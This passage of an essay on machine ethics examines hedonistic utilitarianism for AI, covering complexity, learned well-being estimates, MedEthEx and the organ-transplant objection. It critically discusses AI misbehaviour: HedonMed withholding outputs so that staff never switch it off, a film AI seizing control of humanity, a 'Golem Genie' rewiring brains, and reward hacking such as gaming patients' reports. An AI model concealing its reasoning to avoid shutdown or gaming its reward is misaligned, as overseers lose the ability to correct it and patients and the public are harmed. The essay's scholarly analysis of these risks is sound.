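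Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, works out where the difficulty arises. He begins with an imaginary oracle that immediately gives the moral value of any action. A program can then easily choose from a list by looking up each action once and keeping the best, so the time needed grows in proportion to the length of the list. Jeremy chooses this way, with its user as the oracle.

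The work grows much faster when the program can combine actions into plans. Two good actions may make a bad plan, like two medicines that interact, so the program has to look up every combination. If order also matters, it has to look up every ordering.

| Available actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

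The middle column grows like 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of actions, and the last column grows like *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. These figures assume that the values of plans follow no pattern. If actions never affected one another, the program could choose every action with a positive value and stop. Real cases are in between, since mopping the floor interacts with somebody walking across it but not with watering the plants.

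Without an oracle, the program must also predict. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more likely, with a probability attached to each link. Stenseke reports that computing the probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, whether exactly or approximately. The problem is harder still for a robot such as Utilibot, which cannot observe everything in the house. Finding its best policy over an unlimited future is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

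NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as *n*². An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Stenseke assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and he requires exact answers even in the worst case. On those assumptions, he concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

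P ≠ NP does not determine how slow the exact methods must be. A method that took 2^√n steps would not run in polynomial time, but for *n* = 100 it would need only 1,024 steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for a method that took 2ⁿ. To rule out such methods, researchers relied on a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

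In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of its algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), where *m* is the number of conditions:

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. Anthropic published another such algorithm, found by a research model at the company, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

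Stenseke's NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold, and P versus NP remains open. But NP-hardness is now weaker evidence that exact solutions need exponential time. Stenseke writes as though any problem outside polynomial time takes at least exponential time, and that assumption now has less support. The table of plans is unaffected, because a program that can only query an oracle must query it about every plan in case the last one is the best.

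The new algorithm would make no practical difference to a programmer. According to Computational Complexity, it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, and hardness results that assumed the hypothesis may still be true. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, which covers every formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

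### Whether approximation is enough

The natural reply is that a machine needs only a good action, not the best one. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow tells students that NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up, because modern tools can solve or closely approximate many practical cases. He goes further in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), asking what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that other methods cannot do today.

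Stenseke objects that someone must then decide how close an approximation has to be to the best plan. If the best plan is worth 100, the best available approximation might be worth 50. He also describes a fast way to approximate probabilities in a Bayesian network, which works if none of the network's probabilities are close to zero. But a safety robot needs to account for probabilities close to zero, since fatal accidents at home are rare on any given day.

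Even so, the reply seems right as an answer to Allen and colleagues. People cannot search every plan either, and nobody concludes that they should stop considering consequences. Stenseke notes, as Cloos did, that utilitarians need not use their principle as a procedure for making decisions. An exact calculation would also be of little use with inputs this rough. Changing one label from 2 to 4 raised A's score by a point, so a programmer should probably improve the ratings before the search.

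### Estimates learned from data

Jeremy's ratings come from its user. A program could instead learn to estimate them. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues included a utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether language models can predict people's moral judgements. The task uses pairs of short scenarios that people have ranked by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. The model gives each scenario a score *U*, and training adjusts the scores to fit the rankings through this formula:

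$$P(s_1 \text{ is more pleasant than } s_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(s_1)-U(s_2))}}$$

The scores don't supply the numbers Jeremy needs, because only the difference between two scores affects the model's prediction. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the same prediction as 101.5 and 100.5, so the scale has no natural zero to separate pleasure from pain. The size of the difference is also misleading, because it reflects how predictable the ranking is rather than how much the pleasure differs. Nearly everyone would rather have a biscuit than no biscuit, so the model may put a wide gap between two scenarios that differ by very little pleasure.

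*Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93.8 per cent for conventional machine learning and 93.74 per cent for language models given the same data as sentences. The macro F1 scores, which weight each category of answer equally however few people are in it, were only about 73 per cent. The gap suggests that the models did much worse on the rarer answers. If 90 people in 100 are satisfied, a program that calls everyone satisfied is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every dissatisfied person, and those are the people a utilitarian program most needs to find.

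*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) had six language models predict individual answers to a life satisfaction question in the World Values Survey from profiles of the respondents. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes are more satisfied on average, though they somewhat overstated the difference. Their predictions also varied less from person to person than the real answers did. Suppose a model predicts 5 out of 10 for someone who would answer 2. Helping that person reach 7 would then appear to be a gain of 2 points instead of 5, and a program might send the help elsewhere. The title of *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being -- But Not Equally Everywhere* (2025) indicates that accuracy also varies by place, which is a problem for a theory that counts everyone equally.

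Other researchers test whether models reason like utilitarians. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapts the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which has five statements about promoting everyone's good impartially and four about harming some people for a greater good, and expands it tenfold. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) examines how groups of models judge dilemmas, including whether to push one person to their death to save five, and adds 32 real-life dilemmas. These tests measure which principles a model endorses, but a model could agree with every statement on the Oxford scale and still be unable to predict how annoyed a particular person will be.

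*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gives an example of how easily a model can substitute something else for pleasure. The researchers asked a model about dividing a library budget between busy branches and small ones. Its answer was that, from a utilitarian perspective, funding the busy branches may maximise library use and benefit more people. This counts visits instead of measuring pleasure. A small branch might be the only warm place where a few pensioners meet all week, and Bentham's calculus would include how much they enjoyed it.

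None of these studies measures pleasure. In the ETHICS task, models predict how people rank descriptions of experiences, and in the survey studies they predict what people say about their lives as a whole, not how they feel during the day. Someone dissatisfied with life can still have a pleasant afternoon. Self-reports are good evidence about feelings, and often the best available, but a model that predicts them perfectly will also reproduce any errors in the reports.

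Binmore thinks Bentham may have imagined that a device wired into the brain would one day measure pleasure and pain directly, and Quinn suspects that modern neuroscience would have excited Bentham. Researchers would still have to calibrate such a device by asking people how they felt while it was running.

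## Whether the action with the most pleasure is the right one

Even if every figure a user enters into Jeremy is correct, the action with the highest total could be wrong. Anderson and colleagues set four tests for an ethical theory. Hedonistic act utilitarianism passes the tests of consistency and completeness, because each action has a single total and any list of totals has a highest one, even if several actions share it. The team also thought a programmer could make the theory practical.

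A program that always recommended the alphabetically first action would also pass those three tests. Only the fourth test, agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, could rule it out, and most of those ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism fails that test.

### Killing one person to save five

The team's example is killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The philosopher Christopher Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, describes a doctor who takes the organs of one healthy but lonely and unhappy person and uses them to save five patients. In Jeremy's scoring, with death at −2, survival at +2 and every outcome "very likely", the totals are:

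| Action | Healthy person | Five patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 | 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Refrain | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 5 × −2 × 0.8 = −8.0 | −6.4 |

More accurate measurement would strengthen the case for killing a lonely and unhappy person, because that person has less pleasure to lose than Jeremy's rating implies.

To explain the problem, Grau cites the philosopher John Rawls's remark that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Someone who puts up with an hour at the dentist gets the benefit later, but the healthy person in the doctor's case gets nothing. The sum weighs loss against gain in the same way in both cases, even though in the doctor's case they fall on different people.

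John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most famous successor, tried to show that utilitarianism can account for rights, because protecting people's rights serves the general happiness. If doctors killed for organs, other patients would be afraid to go to hospital. Each patient who is very likely to be somewhat distressed adds −0.8 to the score for killing. The gap between the two actions is 12.8, so 17 frightened patients reverse the result. (Jeremy treats a fright as half as bad as death, and a fairer scale would need many more.)

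This works only if people find out. If the doctor could pass the death off as natural, the total would be 6.4 again. Even when the sum gives the right answer, the reason is strange, since the healthy person is spared to avoid frightening other people.

### Desert and the quality of pleasure

Anderson and Anderson point out in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that what people deserve depends on what they have done. Jeremy asks only about future feelings. Suppose Ann did all the work on a project, Ben did none, and there is one bonus to give. If the bonus would very likely please Ann somewhat (0.8) and Ben very much (1.6), Jeremy chooses Ben. A utilitarian can reply that people stop working when idlers get the bonuses. This reply works well for a firm that pays bonuses every year, but less well for a single gift that nobody else will hear about.

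Promises raise the same difficulty. In one of the Andersons' examples, you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today. A friend whose car has broken down then asks for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Jeremy can count your parents' disappointment and your friend's annoyance, but not the promise or the favour. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross observed that people who keep a promise out of duty think much more about the past than about the results.

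Ross's observation doesn't refute utilitarianism by itself, because an act can be right for reasons that the person doing it never considers. A harder case is a promise that would do slightly more good broken than kept. If breaking it scores 0.1 higher than keeping it, after counting all the disappointment and lost trust, Jeremy recommends breaking it, but most people think so small a difference doesn't justify breaking a promise.

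Bentham wrote that push-pin, a children's game, is as valuable as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill objected that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. A programmer could add a quality factor that multiplies the pleasure of poetry by 3. But if the reason for the factor is that people enjoy poetry more, that enjoyment belongs in the intensity rating. If the reason is that poetry is better in some other way, the program is counting something besides pleasure, which Bentham's theory does not allow.

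This objection seems weaker than the others. Much of what people admire in poetry produces later pleasure, which Bentham's calculus already counts as fecundity. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Heather Roff (2020) gives the example of a parent who plays push-pin and ignores his children. But Bentham can condemn him without ranking the game, because the children's unhappiness counts too.

### Ross's duties and MedEthEx

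The team replaced Bentham's single principle with Ross's prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross suggested seven:

- fidelity, or keeping promises
- reparation, or making up for wrongs
- gratitude
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing good
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm
- self-improvement

Fidelity accounts for the promise to your parents, gratitude for the favour you owe your friend, and justice for Ann's bonus. Nonmaleficence is stronger than beneficence, so the doctor may not kill one person to save five.

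The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes Anderson and colleagues' W.D. prototype as a response to critics of act utilitarianism. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, W.D. leaves its user to rate how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. Ross offered only intuition for settling conflicts between duties. Anderson and colleagues admit that without a better method, Ross's theory can fail all four of their tests, since people can always decide that the duty they prefer is the strongest.

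They therefore built MedEthEx to learn a ranking from examples. It handles one dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties at stake are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. The patient's decision may or may not be fully autonomous, the refusal may cause no harm, some harm or severe harm, and the patient may lose no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit by refusing. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible cases.

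The team trained the program on four of them:

1. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should accept.
2. A patient refuses medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept, since little is at stake.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The doctor should try again.
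4. A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, and the doctor believes that depression is the cause. The doctor should try again.

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Under the rule it found, the doctor should try again if the decision is not fully autonomous and the refusal would cause any harm or lose a large benefit. The doctor therefore accepts all nine of the fully autonomous refusals and only two of the others.

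Anderson and colleagues say that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results could not capture such relationships, and their own numbers support this. Let *n* be the weight of nonmaleficence and *a* the weight of autonomy, and suppose no benefit is at stake. When the decision is not fully autonomous and refusing would do some harm, trying again scores 2 points better on nonmaleficence and 2 points worse on autonomy. The rule is to try again, so *n* must be greater than *a*. When the decision is fully autonomous and the harm is severe, accepting scores 3 points better on autonomy and 4 points worse on nonmaleficence. The rule is to accept, so 3*a* must be greater than 4*n*. No positive weights meet both conditions.

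Getting 18 answers from four examples is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule sorts the cases into four groups and the team supplied one example from each. Without the case of the patient with the facial growth, no training example would have shown that losing a large benefit is reason enough to try again.

The duty levels keep part of Bentham's calculus, since they combine intensity, duration and the number of people affected. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), think this again allows many small gains to outweigh a serious wrong to one person. They imagine a company that helps to imprison an innocent manager to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the violation of the manager's autonomy must count as −10,001 to outweigh their gains, but −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder.

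Their objection would hold against a system that added up duties without limit, but MedEthEx doesn't add them up and scores none above 2. This limit causes a different problem, because helping ten people and helping ten thousand may both score 2.

### Lucas and Comstock's defence of utilitarianism

MedEthEx was bound to do well on agreement with expert intuition, since experts' intuitions supplied its training answers. Lucas and Comstock, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (2015), doubt that intuition should have this authority. They argue as follows:

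1. People have a single duty that outranks all others, which is to satisfice expected welfare.
2. Machines that make decisions have whatever duties people have.
3. So satisficing expected welfare is the duty that outranks all others for these machines too.

To satisfice is to choose something good enough, which need not be the best. Welfare here means happiness.

They support premise 2 by looking for a duty that only machines would have. They find only one candidate, always deferring to human judgement, and reject it because human judgement is prone to bias. This rejection is too hasty, because a machine working from bad estimates also makes mistakes, and even a biased person may notice that something has gone wrong.

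A critic of premise 1 might say that nobody can put a number on friendship. For example, a wedding guest who arrives fifteen minutes late and offers the groom $15 has misunderstood what he did wrong. Lucas and Comstock reply that patients can rate their pain from 1 to 10, and that a program based on Ross's duties also needs numbers. This reply seems fair. Lucas and Comstock don't argue at length for judging acts by their consequences. They mainly say that rival theories rest on assumptions they don't share.

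Lucas and Comstock's best point is that the Andersons may beg the question when they prefer Ross's theory partly because it allows "needed exceptions" to a single principle. Utilitarians dispute whether those exceptions are justified. Lucas and Comstock are right that intuition alone can't settle the matter, since many people once found slavery acceptable. But they agree that ethics has to start from considered moral judgements, and the judgement that a doctor may not kill a patient for organs is about as secure as any.

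Whether their theory permits the killing depends on how they define "good enough". In one passage, a choice is good enough if it makes some people happier "without costing anyone unhappiness". This condition rules out the killing because, compared with doing nothing, it takes everything from the healthy person. But the condition also rules out an ambulance siren that saves a life and wakes one sleeper. And it rules out the killing by treating harming as worse than failing to help, which is Ross's view.

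Elsewhere, Lucas and Comstock weigh one person's happiness against another's. If Paul's medicine would relieve a small pain but Peter will die without it, the doctor should give it to Peter, because everyone's happiness counts equally. Applying the same reasoning to the organ case gives the totals of 6.4 and −6.4 again. Accepting a good enough outcome does not rule out killing when killing is the only option with a positive total.

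Lucas and Comstock also borrow a two-level theory from the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which people should follow ordinary moral rules when they lack the time or information to calculate, and calculate only under ideal conditions. HedonMed, the medical agent they imagine, would do the same. The rules protect patients from human doctors, who almost never have ideal conditions, but this protection weakens as a machine gets faster and better informed, because HedonMed drops the rules once it can finish the calculation.

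Another safeguard is worrying. HedonMed would have a decisive reason not to return a decision so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch the system off. This would keep it in use, but hospital staff might never learn what its calculations favoured.

### Robots that act for themselves

If Jeremy advised a doctor to kill a patient, the doctor would presumably ignore the advice and stop using the program. A robot that acts on its own totals doesn't need anyone to agree first. Grau considers such robots through the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a machine intelligence takes control of humanity to save it from itself.

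He thinks a well-known objection to utilitarianism is weaker for robots than for people. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man has to check that an impartial theory permits him to save his wife, he has "one thought too many". Strict impartiality requires people to set aside attachments that are central to their lives, but a designer can build a robot without them.

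The objection about separate persons is just as strong when the surgeon is a robot, because it concerns the victim, who is no better off. Grau concludes that robots should not treat humans in a utilitarian way. He also thinks a utilitarian machine would be an unsuitable advisor on acts that affect other people, which is an objection to Jeremy. He would allow robots that can feel but have no individual identity to treat one another in a utilitarian way.

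The calculus gives a more acceptable result in another scene from the film. A robot can try to save either a detective, with a 45 per cent chance of success, or a young girl, with an 11 per cent chance. It saves the detective, who never forgives it. Under Bentham's calculus, trying to save the girl would be right only if her survival would produce more than about four times as much happiness as the detective's, which is unlikely even though she is younger. The robot's choice seems defensible because it had to leave somebody behind and did not use anyone as a means of saving someone else.

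The best utilitarian answer to Grau is to evaluate the designer's decision. A designer chooses a policy for every copy of a robot, and the public will probably learn what it is. In the earlier party example, a death that took away thirty years of mild pleasure counted as a loss of 109,500 points, so killing one person to save five gains 4 × 109,500 = 438,000. If one such killing a year made ten million people mildly anxious for an hour each, their anxiety would subtract ten million points. A utilitarian designer would therefore build robots that refuse to kill. This answers the practical worry better for robots than for a lone surgeon, who might keep a killing secret. It does not answer Grau's moral point, because the calculation still leaves out the victim's rights.

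The Andersons would keep machines out of situations where ethicists disagree about the right action. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may still face one, and that doing nothing is also a choice. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons call it unfair to reject machine ethics because of a few extreme dilemmas, since not every ethical decision is a matter of life and death. This defence is reasonable for a robot that reminds people to take their medicine.

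### A very powerful machine told to maximise pleasure

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine a "Golem Genie", a machine that nobody can stop and that will enforce whatever moral theory it is given, literally and for ever, throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it would turn all available matter into copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If its instructions mentioned only human pleasure, it might rewire people's brains so that they got the greatest possible pleasure from lying still on the ground.

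If the same matter can support either one person or a thousand small, blissful minds, Bentham's calculus favours the minds because their total pleasure is greater. The arithmetic is correct, but most people are dismayed by such worlds. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from this dismay that pleasure is not the only thing people value.

A utilitarian could reply that "everyone affected" means only the people who exist whatever the machine does. The pleasure of new minds would then not count, so the machine would have no reason to replace people with them, but it would still have a strong reason to rewire the people who already exist.

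*Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* responds to Muehlhauser and Helm. It argues that the need to state an ethical theory formally is a reason to give up some intuitions, and that people are less inclined to reject a theory as too uncomfortable to apply when someone else has to apply it. A hedonist could use the same argument to accept the rewired world. A preference utilitarian, who counts what people want instead of how much pleasure they feel, can object that hardly anyone wants to be rewired. But Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine told to satisfy people's desires could change them so that people want only to lie on the ground.

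Intuitions about tiny minds filling the universe may well be unreliable. But even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true should hesitate to give the Genie its instructions, because they are permanent and nobody could undo the result if hedonism is false.

### Does reinforcement learning make machines utilitarian?

Roff thinks something close to Bentham's theory enters AI systems without anyone choosing it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Roff compares the reward to pleasure and concludes that the program is like a crude hedonistic act utilitarian. Utilibot's planning equation has this form.

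Roff is right that reinforcement learning maximises something, but wrong that it is hedonistic. A chess program's reward for winning is not anybody's pleasure, and the program doesn't add up people's feelings. In one of Roff's examples of act utilitarianism going wrong, someone jumps a queue because he thinks his own time is worth more, but Bentham would count the annoyance of everyone behind him. A designer can choose to make the reward equal to the total happiness of everyone affected, but reinforcement learning doesn't require it.

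Roff also compares known problems in AI safety with old objections to utilitarianism. A program rewarded for one thing may damage whatever its reward leaves out. It may also find a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Roff likens this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any pleasant experience they liked while they ignored the real world. A utilitarian can reasonably answer that an agent that shuts itself away to enjoy maximum reward leaves everyone else's suffering as it was, and that suffering would count against it in Bentham's sum.

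The answer is less helpful to a programmer, who has to reward some measurable sign of happiness. A robot rewarded when patients report feeling well might learn to get more favorable reports without making anyone feel better.

Roff's suggested remedies include constraints on what a system may do and a form of satiation, in which the system registers that it has had enough reward. Satiation would stop a machine from turning the whole universe into pleasure. It would not save the healthy person in the doctor's case if killing that person were the easiest way to get enough reward, but a constraint against killing would.
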